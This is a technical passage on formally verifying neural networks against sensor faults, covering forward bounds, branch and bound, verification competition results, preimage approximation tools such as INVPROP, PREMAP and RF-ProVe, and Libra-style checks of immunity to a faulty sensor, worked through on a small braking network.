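Thales used the SMT tool Marabou in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* because it is complete for small ReLU networks. Marabou could verify the networks inside the satellite algorithm but not the whole algorithm, which had not been designed to be formally verified.

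Mixed-integer linear programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ ua
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. If a can also take fractional values, these constraints reduce to the triangle.

With k undecided neurons, an exact solver may have to consider 2ᵏ combinations. The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) computes tight bounds before solving to reduce k, because a decided neuron needs no binary variable. It succeeded on networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but it only considered inputs very similar to ordinary images.

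For the braking network over the whole sensor range, both neurons are undecided and there are four combinations:

- If both are inactive, y is 0.
- If only h₁ is active, y is positive and at most 1.2.
- If only h₂ is active, y = 1 − v − d. Speeds in this region are at most d − 0.2, so y is at least −0.8.
- If both are active, y = 1.2 − 2d, which is also at least −0.8.

Together they give the true range of [−0.8, 1.2].

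### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts with a bound that is quick to compute. Where that bound fails to prove the property, the method splits the problem in two, either by dividing an input's range or by fixing the mode of an undecided neuron, and computes a new bound for each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample.

Plain interval analysis does not prove braking for a bias of at most 0.05 over the whole speed range, but splitting the range at 0.45 makes the proof succeed. For speeds in [0.3, 0.45], h₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.05. For speeds in [0.45, 0.6], h₁ is at least 0.2 and h₂ is at most 0.05, so y is at least 0.15.

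Cutting inputs works well for networks with few inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle, but a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, too many to divide this way. For such networks, tools usually fix neuron modes instead. A ReLU network has finitely many combinations of modes, so this procedure always finishes if an exact linear solver handles the final cases. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes VeriNet, an entrant that combined symbolic intervals with linear programming in this way and used branch and bound to achieve completeness.

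All the methods in the next table are sound as long as the software handles rounding correctly.

| Method | Lower bound on y over the whole range (true value −0.8) | Complete | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | No | About two ordinary runs of the network |
| Linear relaxation | −0.9 | No | Higher, but polynomial in network size |
| SMT or mixed-integer programming | −0.8 | Yes | Up to 2ᵏ cases for k undecided neurons |
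| Branch and bound on neuron modes | −0.8 | Yes | Same worst case, often far less in practice |

The 2026 competition shows how much splitting helps. Its benchmark for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs, contains 186 properties, of which 139 hold. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that uses linear relaxation without splitting, proved 54 of the 139. Agate, an early prototype that uses plain intervals and splits the inputs, proved 85. Three tools that combine better bounds with branch and bound proved all 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, within a limit of 116 seconds per property. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others did not finish. The comparison between tools is rough because SuperSimple ran on different hardware.

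### Why wide input sets are harder

A neuron is decided when all its possible sums fall on one side of zero, and a wider input set makes this less likely. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and its sum is 1 at the centre of the input set. If each input can change by 0.01 in either direction, the sum changes by at most 0.1 and the neuron stays active. If each input can change by 0.5, the sum can be anywhere from −4 to 6, so the neuron is undecided. At z = 0, the triangle then allows an output of up to 2.4, although the true output is 0. This error enters the sums of the next layer, where it can leave more neurons undecided.

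The braking network has no undecided neurons over the expected set and two over the whole sensor range. Widening the input set can also add undecided neurons in a network with thousands of neurons, so a tool that handles small pixel noise may fail on a stuck sensor.

Wider sets also make more properties false. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 photographs for convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. A network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of them against such changes. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. The second network was less accurate and had more real counterexamples. Difficulty for the tool does not explain the drop in certified images, because timeouts also fell, from 6.58% to 1.34% of the images. A change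 of 8/255 is about 3% of a pixel's range, whereas a dead pixel can change by the full range.

### Verifying against changes that resemble sensor faults

Small independent changes to every pixel are a poor model of dirt, fog or glare. *DeepCert* (2021) makes this argument for blur, haze and changes in contrast, which are typically large by the usual measures of pixel noise. Mixing 30% white into an image, as haze might, changes a black pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than 70 times the change of 1/255 allowed in one common benchmark for image networks. DeepCert encodes blur, haze and contrast changes directly and checks their effects with both testing and formal verification. The results are meant to help engineers choose a classifier for the conditions in which it will operate.

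A large change to an input can still be manageable to analyze if a few numbers describe it. One example is a bias field, a smooth change in brightness across an image. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a benchmark in which an added layer turns 16 numbers into a bias field and applies it to a CIFAR-10 photograph. The verification tool then has to search 16 dimensions instead of 3,072, although the network after the layer is still large, with 363,000 parameters and 45,000 nodes. The extra input for a shared bias uses the same construction.

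*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) encodes a convolutional network together with geometric and brightness changes as one mixed-integer program. Camera movement in three dimensions, which a fault such as a loose mount would produce, is harder to model because nearby objects shift more than distant ones. For certain scenes, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives a formula that gives the pixel values from the camera's pose, and uses it to verify networks without simulating the camera. Tests found systematic weaknesses to such movement in competition networks, and a runway classifier was also vulnerable.

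Occlusion is the closest match to dirt on a lens. *OccRob* (2023) considers a rectangular patch that can lie anywhere in the image, including where it covers some pixels only partly. A classifier is robust if it gives the original class for every position of the patch. In a 32-by-32 image, a 10-by-10 patch has 529 positions even if it moves only in whole pixels. In a uniform occlusion, the whole patch has one colour, so a patch of this size adds one unknown brightness in a greyscale image. In a multiform occlusion, each covered pixel can change separately, up to a limit, so the patch adds 100 unknowns. A black uniform patch also describes a block of missing pixels.

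OccRob proves that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks even when the patch is a single colour, which reduces the number of unknowns. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose weights or signals take only two values. For these networks, restricting the patch to one colour plays a key role in reducing the complexity.

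All of these methods start from a particular image. A global property covers every possible input, which suits faulty sensors better, but it is hard to define. No useful classifier is robust everywhere, because a tiny change to an input on the border between two classes alters the answer. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) therefore requires a stable answer only where the network is confident enough. The definition covers meaningless noise as well as real images, and networks can be very confident about noise. Because the stable answer doesn't have to be correct, a classifier could be proven robust even if it consistently gives the same wrong label to images from a blinded camera.

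Verifying an image classifier requires a description of which images are realistic. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images. A classifier passes if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every small change to the random numbers still produces an image that it classifies correctly. This covers far more images than a list of test images does, but only those the generator can produce. A generator trained on clean photographs is unlikely to reproduce the effect of a cracked lens.

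### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP 2026 is the most recent comparison of forward tools on shared problems. It had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, compared with eight teams and 25 benchmarks in the 2025 edition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the regular track's 3,373 properties, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and settled 3,108.

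These shares are weak evidence about a new problem, because participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the regular track. The table lists the benchmarks closest to sensor faults, with the best result any tool achieved on each.

| Benchmark | What varies | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | Sensor measurements from an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 62 |
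| MetaRoom | Camera position or angle | 466,000–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Distribution shift | Shear of a handwritten digit | 342,000–855,000 | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft position and heading, two environment variables | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle, four environment variables | 500,000–68 million | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Cersyve | The entire bounded state of a control system | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

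Collins RUL, the remaining-life benchmark, is the only one of these whose networks take sensor measurements over time as input, and seven tools decided every instance in it. Its local properties could represent a biased or noisy sensor, but they vary at most 16 of a network's 400 to 800 inputs. A sensor stuck throughout the recorded period could change more inputs than that, and by more than the 40% the properties allow.

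The MetaRoom result is less impressive than it looks because it covers such small camera movements. The benchmark's description gives examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees, and a knock to a camera mount would move the camera much further.

LinearizeNN and cGAN place a learned image generator in front of the network, so a verification tool can vary the distance or the aircraft's position instead of individual pixels. This reduces the problem to four or five inputs and makes it feasible to verify networks with millions of parameters. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

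The Cersyve benchmark comes closest to the wide coverage that Urban and Miné wanted. Its properties must hold throughout a bounded state space, and three tools settled all 12. However, its networks are tiny, with two to six inputs, and receive the true state instead of a sensor reading. The number of inputs seems to matter more than network size. In TLLVerifyBench, five tools settled every property over a wide square of inputs, for randomly generated networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters.

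None of the benchmark descriptions mentions a stuck, biased or missing sensor as a fault to verify against. The traffic-sign recognition benchmark was motivated partly by occlusion, but its properties concern small changes to every pixel. The best tool refuted 36 of the 45 properties and no tool proved any, so some perception networks are still far from being verified.

The competition also tests whether tools are as sound as their methods. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner gave one, and Vibecheck gave none.

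Some errors may escape this check, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and rely on other tools to find a counterexample to a false proof. On a benchmark of 200 properties for vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all of them as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its results may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools as a result.

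Rounding can make verification tools give contradictory results. On a benchmark of 50 properties for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported that 34 hold, and Vibecheck reported counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so the tools disagree about at least one property. Neither lost points, probably because of a rule for borderline cases. A counterexample that violates the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but does not overturn another tool's proof.

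## Backward analysis, from a dangerous output to the readings that cause it

Backward analysis starts from an output that an engineer wants to avoid and computes which readings produce it. The engineer has to describe only the bad output and the sensor range, which are usually easier to write down than every reading a working or failing sensor might deliver. In the braking example, the bad output is y ≤ 0, which leaves the brakes off, and the sensor range is the square where d and v each lie between 0 and 1.

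Backward analysis of a network f starts from a set of dangerous outputs S and computes its preimage, the set of all readings x in the sensor range R for which f(x) lies in S. The preimage identifies the readings that cause dangerous outputs, which an engineer can learn little about from a failed forward proof.

A preimage doesn't separate faulty readings from healthy ones. Leaving the brakes off is correct on a clear road, so the preimage of y ≤ 0 contains many readings that a healthy sensor delivers in harmless situations. These readings are dangerous only if a fault produces them in front of an obstacle, and the fault model specifies when that can happen.

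### The preimage in the braking example

With only two hidden neurons, an engineer can work out the preimage by hand from the four combinations of active and inactive neurons.

| Active neurons | Readings with this combination | Output y | Which of them fail to brake | Share of the sensor range that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | v ≤ d − 0.2 and v ≤ 1 − d | 0 | All | 16% |
| Only h₁ | v > d − 0.2 and v ≤ 1 − d | v − d + 0.2 | None | 0% |
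| Only h₂ | v ≤ d − 0.2 and v > 1 − d | 1 − v − d | All | 16% |
| Both | v > d − 0.2 and v > 1 − d | 1.2 − 2d | Those with d ≥ 0.6 | 16% |

Together, the three failing pieces cover exactly the readings where d is at least 0.6 or v is at most d − 0.2. The system fails to brake on these readings, which make up 48% of the sensor range.

Backward analysis settles a case that forward analysis left open, in which a distance sensor is stuck at an unknown value while the speed is between 0.3 and 0.6. The system brakes at all of these speeds if the sensor sticks below 0.5, and at none of them if it sticks at 0.6 or above. If the sensor sticks between 0.5 and 0.6, whether the system brakes depends on the speed.

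The 48% is a share of the square's area. It isn't the probability of a failure, because real readings don't spread evenly over the sensor range.

### Why networks are hard to invert

A network usually has no inverse function, because many inputs lead to the same output. In the braking example, every reading in the first row of the table gives y = 0, so the output alone can't identify the reading.

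The preimage can also have a huge number of pieces, because each combination of neuron modes may contribute one. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, note that computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, at least as difficult as NP-complete ones. Computing it requires accounting for every bad input, whereas ordinary verification only has to determine whether one exists.

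Computing exact preimages is slow even for tiny networks. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier exact method on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, which assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking spaces. The method took about 53 minutes per parking space, although the preimages had only 7 to 20 pieces. For the VCAS aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it took an average of 106 minutes and produced 131 pieces.

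Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, identify a further obstacle for tools built for forward analysis. These tools need tight bounds on the hidden neurons, which they derive from limits on the input. The bounds become almost meaningless if the only limit is that the input belongs to the valid domain. This is the case when an engineer analyses a whole sensor range.

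### What outer and inner approximations prove

Practical tools therefore approximate the preimage. An over-approximation contains every reading that can cause the dangerous output, and an under-approximation contains only readings that do.

In the braking example, the tightest box around the preimage is d ≥ 0.2, at any speed. It covers 80% of the sensor range, which is 1.67 times the area of the preimage. This approximation ratio is the usual measure of how loose an over-approximation is, and a ratio of 1 would be exact. The box proves that the system brakes at every distance reading below 0.2.

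The box d ≥ 0.6 lies inside the preimage and covers 83% of it, so the brakes provably stay off at every distance reading of 0.6 or more. The two boxes leave the readings with d between 0.2 and 0.6 undecided. These readings make up 40% of the sensor range, but only a fifth of them are dangerous.

An engineer who mistook the inner box for a complete list of dangerous readings would count a reading of d = 0.4 and v = 0.1 as safe, even though the system doesn't brake there.

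Every result about the readings that cause dangerous outputs also gives a result about the safe readings. For example, the readings outside an over-approximation of the dangerous set form an under-approximation of the safe set. Some tools therefore compute such an under-approximation directly, which proves the same kind of fact.

A box is a poor fit for many preimages, but other convex shapes can do better. The smallest convex set around the braking preimage adds a slanted edge, v ≤ 2.5(d − 0.2), and covers 60% of the sensor range, for a ratio of 1.25. It is still larger than the preimage because the preimage has a notch that any convex set around it must fill in. If the sensor range is cut at d = 0.6, the part of the preimage on each side is convex, so two convex sets describe the preimage exactly.

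### How INVPROP works

Kotha and colleagues developed INVPROP, an algorithm that computes over-approximations of preimages. For a given direction c, it searches for the smallest value of c·x among all inputs x that produce the dangerous output. If this minimum is m, every such input satisfies c·x ≥ m, so the preimage lies on one side of a straight boundary. Repeating the calculation in other directions adds more boundaries. A box needs two per input variable, a lower and an upper limit.

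Finding the exact minimum requires solving a mixed-integer program. INVPROP replaces each undecided ReLU with the triangle used in forward analysis, which gives a linear program. It then works with the dual of that program, which includes a multiplier γ ≥ 0 for the output constraint.

The braking example shows how this produces a bound. Suppose the tool wants the smallest distance reading d at which the brakes stay off. All such readings have y ≤ 0, so d is at least d + γy for any γ ≥ 0. Over the whole sensor range, the triangles give h₁ ≥ v − d + 0.2 and h₂ ≤ (v + d)/2. With γ = 2/3, this gives:

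d + (2/3)y ≥ d + (2/3)(v − d + 0.2) − (1/3)(v + d) = v/3 + 0.133

Since v can't be negative, every reading that leaves the brakes off has d ≥ 0.133. The true limit is 0.2, so the bound is correct but loose. A different γ would also give a valid bound, perhaps a weaker one. INVPROP can therefore search for good multipliers by gradient ascent, and stopping the search early makes the bound looser but still valid. The calculation runs on graphics processors and needs no linear-programming solver.

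INVPROP then uses the output constraint to tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons. Over the whole sensor range, the weighted sum for h₂, which is v + d − 1, can be as low as −1. But dangerous readings have d ≥ 0.133, so their sum is at least −0.867. This narrows the triangle for h₂, and recomputing raises the lower limit on d to 0.177. Another round raises it to 0.192, and further rounds approach 0.2.

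An ordinary forward tool can calculate bounds in one pass because each layer's bounds depend only on the layers before it. In INVPROP, the bounds also depend on later layers, through the output constraint, so the algorithm must pass over the whole network repeatedly. The tightened bounds can be reused for every direction c, which saves computation when the preimage needs many boundaries. Kotha and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth. They also expect the method to work best with boxes when there are many inputs.

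### Early results with INVPROP

One of the first tests used a network that detects unfamiliar inputs. The network takes two numbers as input and outputs three scores, one for each of two familiar classes and one for "unfamiliar". Its training data included artificial examples of the unfamiliar class. It accepts an input as familiar if either class score exceeds the "unfamiliar" score. The preimage of acceptance is the set of all inputs that the network accepts. An over-approximation contains this whole set, so the network is certain to flag any input outside the over-approximation as unfamiliar.

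Kotha and colleagues surrounded the accepted inputs with 40 straight boundaries:

| Method | Divides the input space | Approximation ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixed-integer encoding | No | 1.47 | 1,562 seconds |
| INVPROP | No | 4.39 | 3.8 seconds |
| INVPROP | Yes, into four parts | 1.14 | 12 seconds |

INVPROP's best result was tighter than the exact encoding's and about 130 times faster to compute, but only INVPROP divided the input space. The accepted inputs form a non-convex set, and without dividing the space, even an exact solver can only produce a convex set. Much of the improvement to 1.14 therefore comes from the division. When neither method divided the space, INVPROP was about 400 times faster, but its result was three times as loose.

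The result is still a useful contrast to Hein and colleagues' finding that ordinary ReLU classifiers become highly confident far from their training data. Here a proof covers a detector's response to every unfamiliar input in a bounded region, not just a sample. The proof concerns only what the network accepts, though, and an accepted input could still be unlike the training data.

INVPROP can also help prove ordinary robustness. The output constraint is then that the network misclassifies the input. If the resulting bounds contradict each other, the network misclassifies no input in the set. On 200 properties of handwritten-digit networks, adding INVPROP to α,β-CROWN raised the number proved from 149 to 154.

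Kotha and colleagues also tried this on an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. They set aside 348 properties that α,β-CROWN could prove immediately. Of the remaining 116, it proved 48 alone and six more with INVPROP, within five minutes each. The test only checked whether a bad input existed within a limited set of changes to an image. They did not compute the preimage of an output over all possible images, so the result is little evidence that this can be done for a network of this size.

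### PREMAP and approximations from the inside

Zhang and colleagues designed PREMAP to produce both over-approximations and under-approximations. It represents each as a union of polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and the polytopes don't overlap. The algorithm works in four steps:

1. It computes linear bounds on the output over the whole input region. Where the bounds guarantee the chosen output, the inputs belong to the under-approximation. Where they rule it out, the inputs lie outside the over-approximation.
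2. It estimates by random sampling which part of the region has the largest gap between the approximation and the true preimage.
3. It cuts that part in two, either at a value of one input or at the point where a neuron changes mode.
4. It computes new bounds for both halves, and repeats the process until the approximation is close enough or time runs out.

The user can stop PREMAP at any time and still have a valid approximation. PREMAP proves that its polytopes lie inside the preimage or cover it, but it estimates the sizes of the sets by sampling. The 90% in a statement such as "these polytopes contain 90% of the dangerous readings" is therefore an estimate.

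For the braking example, the initial linear bound is y ≤ 1.6 − 1.6d − 0.4v. This guarantees that the brakes stay off wherever d is at least 1 − v/4. That region is a triangle containing only about a quarter of the dangerous readings.

Splitting the readings where h₁ switches between inactive and active gives the exact set of dangerous readings, the preimage, in one step. Where h₁ is inactive, y equals −h₂, which is never positive, so every reading with v ≤ d − 0.2 is dangerous. Where h₁ is active, the bound becomes y ≤ 1.2 − 2d, so every reading with d ≥ 0.6 is dangerous.

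If we cut at h₂ instead, the new bounds on the two halves guarantee no additional readings. PREMAP would still cut at h₂ first, because it prefers the neuron that divides the region most evenly. Cutting at h₂ divides the square in half, while cutting at h₁ divides it into 32% and 68%. After the cut at h₂, each half still needs its own cut at h₁, so PREMAP makes three cuts instead of one. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, found that choosing the most even split also worked poorly in larger networks. Their improved tool, PREMAP2, instead chooses neurons by estimating how much each one's relaxation loosens the bounds.

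PREMAP was far faster than the exact method in tests by Zhang and colleagues. For the parking network, it took about one second on average to find four polytopes that covered 94.5% of the preimage. For VCAS, it took about 11 seconds and used 15 polytopes to cover 90.8%. Over-approximating the VCAS preimages took about one second, and one polytope with a ratio of 1.04 was typically enough.

They also compared PREMAP with a later version of INVPROP on three small controllers, which balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole), land a spacecraft (Lunarlander) and bring an aircraft into formation (Dubinsrejoin). On the formation task, PREMAP's over-approximation was tighter, with a ratio of 1.23 against 1.88, and took 9 seconds against INVPROP's 361. INVPROP's was tighter on the pole task, at 1.12 against 1.24, but it ran for 225 seconds, while PREMAP stopped after 6 seconds because it had met its target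 of 1.25.

Wider sensor ranges make the calculation slower. When Zhang and colleagues tripled the range of one velocity in the formation task, the time for an under-approximation rose from 183 to 590 seconds, and the number of polytopes from 211 to 677. Both increases were roughly in proportion to the size of the region. Tripling the ranges of five inputs would make the region 243 times larger, and if the time kept growing in proportion, the calculation would take more than 12 hours.

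Björklund and colleagues later used PREMAP2 to analyse the same detector of unfamiliar inputs that Kotha and colleagues had used. On an ordinary processor, PREMAP2 took 2.9 seconds to find an over-approximation with a ratio of at most 1.1, and 6.9 seconds to find an under-approximation that covered at least 90% of the accepted inputs. Together, the two approximations identify inputs the detector certainly flags and inputs it certainly accepts, with a narrow undecided band between them. INVPROP had identified only the inputs the detector certainly flags.

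### RF-ProVe and probabilistic guarantees

Marzari and colleagues argue that a small, controlled error is acceptable because exact preimages are hard to compute. Their method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees to separate the inputs that produce the chosen output from the rest. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every sampled input produced the chosen output, because these may lie inside the preimage.

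A box with only a few samples could pass by luck, so RF-ProVe tests it with fresh random inputs and discards it if any of them gives a different output. If less than a fraction R of the box belongs to the preimage, the chance that all n random inputs pass is below Rⁿ. To keep this chance below δ, the method needs n ≥ ln δ / ln R. Marzari and colleagues chose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which gives 1,379 inputs. If all of them pass, there is 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of the box lies outside the preimage.

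This confidence applies to each box separately. If a run tested 1,000 boxes that all fell just short of the required purity, about one would pass by luck on average.

The table compares RF-ProVe with PREMAP, using Marzari and colleagues' runs of both. Coverage is the estimated share of the preimage inside the boxes or polytopes, and error is the share of the result outside the preimage.

| Task | Method | Boxes or polytopes | Coverage | Error | Time |
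|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 seconds |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 seconds |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 seconds |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 seconds |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 seconds |
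| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

The fresh tests matter. Without them, the error on Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin was about 3.5%.

RF-ProVe also handled synthetic problems with up to 30 inputs, more than twice as many as in the tasks above. Coverage stayed above 75%, and the error stayed below the 5% that Marzari and colleagues allowed in this test. But the formal guarantee on coverage weakens quickly as inputs are added. For N inputs, the guaranteed minimum is ((k − 2)/k)ᴺ of the preimage, where k describes how wide the preimage's parts are compared with the smallest box the trees can form. With k = 10, that is 64% for two inputs and about 0.1% for 30. The measured coverage was much higher, but it is an estimate for the problems tested.

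Even a 0.5% error is harder to accept when sensors can fail, because the figure holds only if inputs are spread evenly over the box. A stuck sensor can deliver the same reading for hours, and if that reading falls in the unsafe 0.5% of a box labelled safe, the system fails the whole time. RF-ProVe therefore seems better suited to finding and describing dangerous regions than to certifying that a region is safe.

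### How far this is from camera images

Apart from the robustness proofs, all the results above concern networks with at most 30 inputs. That is enough for a controller that reads a few distances and speeds, but far fewer than the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph.

The preimage experiments on images start from one picture and let only part of it vary. Zhang and colleagues used handwritten digits and allowed every pixel in a rectangular patch to take any value, which is a good model of a cluster of dead pixels or a patch of opaque dirt. They looked for patch contents that certainly leave the classification correct. The difficulty rose abruptly with the size of the patch:

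- For a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre, PREMAP covered the whole preimage in 2.6 seconds.
- For 4 by 4 pixels in the centre, it covered 43% after 514 seconds.
- For 7 by 7 pixels in a corner, it covered 86% in 6 seconds.
- For 8 by 7 pixels in a corner, it covered 21% after 677 seconds.

Patches in the corner are easier to analyse because the pixels there usually have less influence on the output. The same speck of dirt on a vehicle camera may therefore be easy or hard to analyse depending on where it lands.

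PREMAP2 extends PREMAP to colour pictures and convolutional networks. Björklund and colleagues tested it on traffic signs, with patches of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels in random positions. It had ten minutes to find an under-approximation that covered 90% of the patch contents that leave the classification correct. PREMAP2 succeeded in 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36% for PREMAP.

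Over-approximations succeeded in 94% of cases for both networks, but many of these cases were trivial. Most patches don't change the predicted class whatever they contain, so the set of all possible patches is already a close over-approximation. In the nontrivial cases, the success rates were 61% and 50%.

They also modelled a sunbeam across a stop sign. Each pixel in an irregular triangle could take any value from its original brightness to white, which closely matches the earlier description of glare. In another test, they moved a 4-by-4 patch across a picture of a speed-limit sign and estimated how many of the patch's possible contents would change the classification at each position. An engineer could use a map of these estimates to find where dirt would do the most harm, although the estimates come from sampling and are not proof by themselves.

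Even the largest of these patches lets only 108 of the picture's 3,072 numbers vary, or 3.5%, and the result holds for that picture alone. A camera image of a million colour pixels has three million numbers, and a camera can fail while viewing any scene.

More computing power would not entirely solve the problem. Almost all possible images are random noise, so a set that covered 90% of a preimage by volume could leave out every image that looks like a road. PREMAP2 lets the user give more weight in the estimate to inputs that matter more, such as patches no brighter than the rest of a dark picture, but someone still has to describe which images a real camera could deliver.

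## Combining forward and backward analysis to cover the whole input range

Forward analysis over a whole sensor range cannot determine the mode of many neurons, so backward analysis has to follow both modes of each of them. Combining the two can reduce this work. A forward pass over a small part of the range takes little computation and determines the mode of many neurons, which leaves fewer cases for a backward pass to follow.

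*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents Libra, which is built on this idea and is the only example Urban and Miné cite for their proposal. A network passes Libra's check if changing only the chosen input, such as a loan applicant's age, never changes the decision. The check covers all combinations of the other inputs, including those that appear in no data set.

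### How Libra divides the work

Backward analysis alone could, in principle, find where a network's decision depends on a chosen input. An engineer would compute the set of inputs that lead to each decision, drop the chosen input from each set, and look for overlaps. Suppose a bank's network denies loans of more than 10,000 to people over 60 and approves all other requests. Without age, the denials cover amounts above 10,000 and the approvals cover every amount. The two sets overlap above 10,000, so the decision depends on age only for those amounts.

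For a network with n hidden neurons, this calculation may have to follow 2ⁿ combinations of modes. Libra reduces the number as follows:

1. A forward pass computes bounds for every neuron over a box of inputs, starting with the whole input space.
2. If only one decision is possible in the box, Libra marks the box as finished, because no input can change the decision there.
3. If several decisions are possible but at most U neurons are undecided, Libra keeps the box for backward analysis.
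4. Otherwise, Libra cuts the box in half and repeats the forward pass on each half. If the box has already reached a minimum size L, Libra excludes it instead.
5. Libra groups the kept boxes by activation pattern, which lists the decided neurons and their modes. It runs a backward analysis for each pattern, several at a time on different processors, and then looks for overlaps within each box.

Libra never cuts along the chosen input. A cut at age 50, for example, would put younger and older applicants in different boxes, and analyzing each box separately would not reveal that the network treats them differently.

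Urban and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has four hidden neurons and two inputs, the credit amount and the applicant's age, both scaled between 0 and 1. They set U to 2 and L to 0.25.

| Credit amount | Undecided neurons | What Libra does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | Cuts the box |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | Proves that age never matters |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4 | Cuts the box |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | Finds that age matters from 0.54 upwards |
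| 0.75 to 1 | More than 2 | Excludes the box |

One backward analysis is enough for both kept boxes, because every neuron decided in the second box has the same mode in the first. Libra analyses 75% of the input space and finds that the decision depends on age in 21% of the whole space.

*Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides (Urban, 2024), gives the weights of this network, which show how narrowly the last box failed. For a credit amount c and an age a, one neuron's weighted sum is 1.88 − 1.25c − 0.64a. The sum is at least 0.30 for amounts up to 0.75, so the neuron is active at every age. At c = a = 1 the sum is −0.01, which is enough to leave the neuron undecided in the last box.

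The excluded box also contains inputs for which age changes the decision. At a credit amount of 0.8, the model with the same weights approves the youngest applicant and denies the oldest.

### Immunity to a failed sensor

Urban and colleagues designed Libra for fairness and did not apply it to sensors, but the property it checks is useful for them too. Let s be the reading from one sensor and x the network's other inputs. If the decision at x is the same for every s in the sensor range, no fault in that sensor can change it, so the system is immune to the sensor at x.

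Immunity covers stuck, drifting and missing readings, so the engineer does not need a fault model for that sensor beyond its range. The engineer also does not have to specify the correct decision for readings that make no physical sense, because the check only compares the network's decisions with one another.

In the braking example, the system always brakes when the distance reading is below 0.2 and never brakes when it is 0.6 or more, whatever the speed reading. A faulty speed sensor therefore cannot change the braking decision over 60% of the distance range. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the system brakes only if the speed reading is above the distance reading minus 0.2. If the software replaces a missing speed with 0, the system still brakes at a distance reading of 0.1 but not at 0.3.

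At every speed, the system is vulnerable to faults in the distance sensor, because it brakes at a distance reading of 0 and doesn't brake at a reading of 1.

A sensor that passed this test everywhere would be useless, since its readings would never affect the system's decisions. The test is useful for mapping where the system depends on each sensor. But a decision that is immune to a sensor's faults can still be wrong. For example, the system never brakes at distance readings of 0.6 or more, whatever the speed reading, and that may be wrong for a fast vehicle.

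Redundant sensors can widen the range of inputs over which a faulty sensor can't change the decision. Suppose a simpler system brakes whenever the median of three distance readings is below 0.6. If two sensors read 0.20 and 0.25, the system brakes whatever the third reads, but if they read 0.55 and 0.65, the decision depends on the third. When healthy sensors err by at most 0.05, two of them can fall on opposite sides of 0.6 only if the true distance is within 0.05 of that threshold.

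If several sensors may fail together, the user has to choose them together, which Libra allows. For example, when all three sensors read 0.2, a fault in any one of them would not change the system's decision, but two sensors stuck at 1 would still release the brakes.

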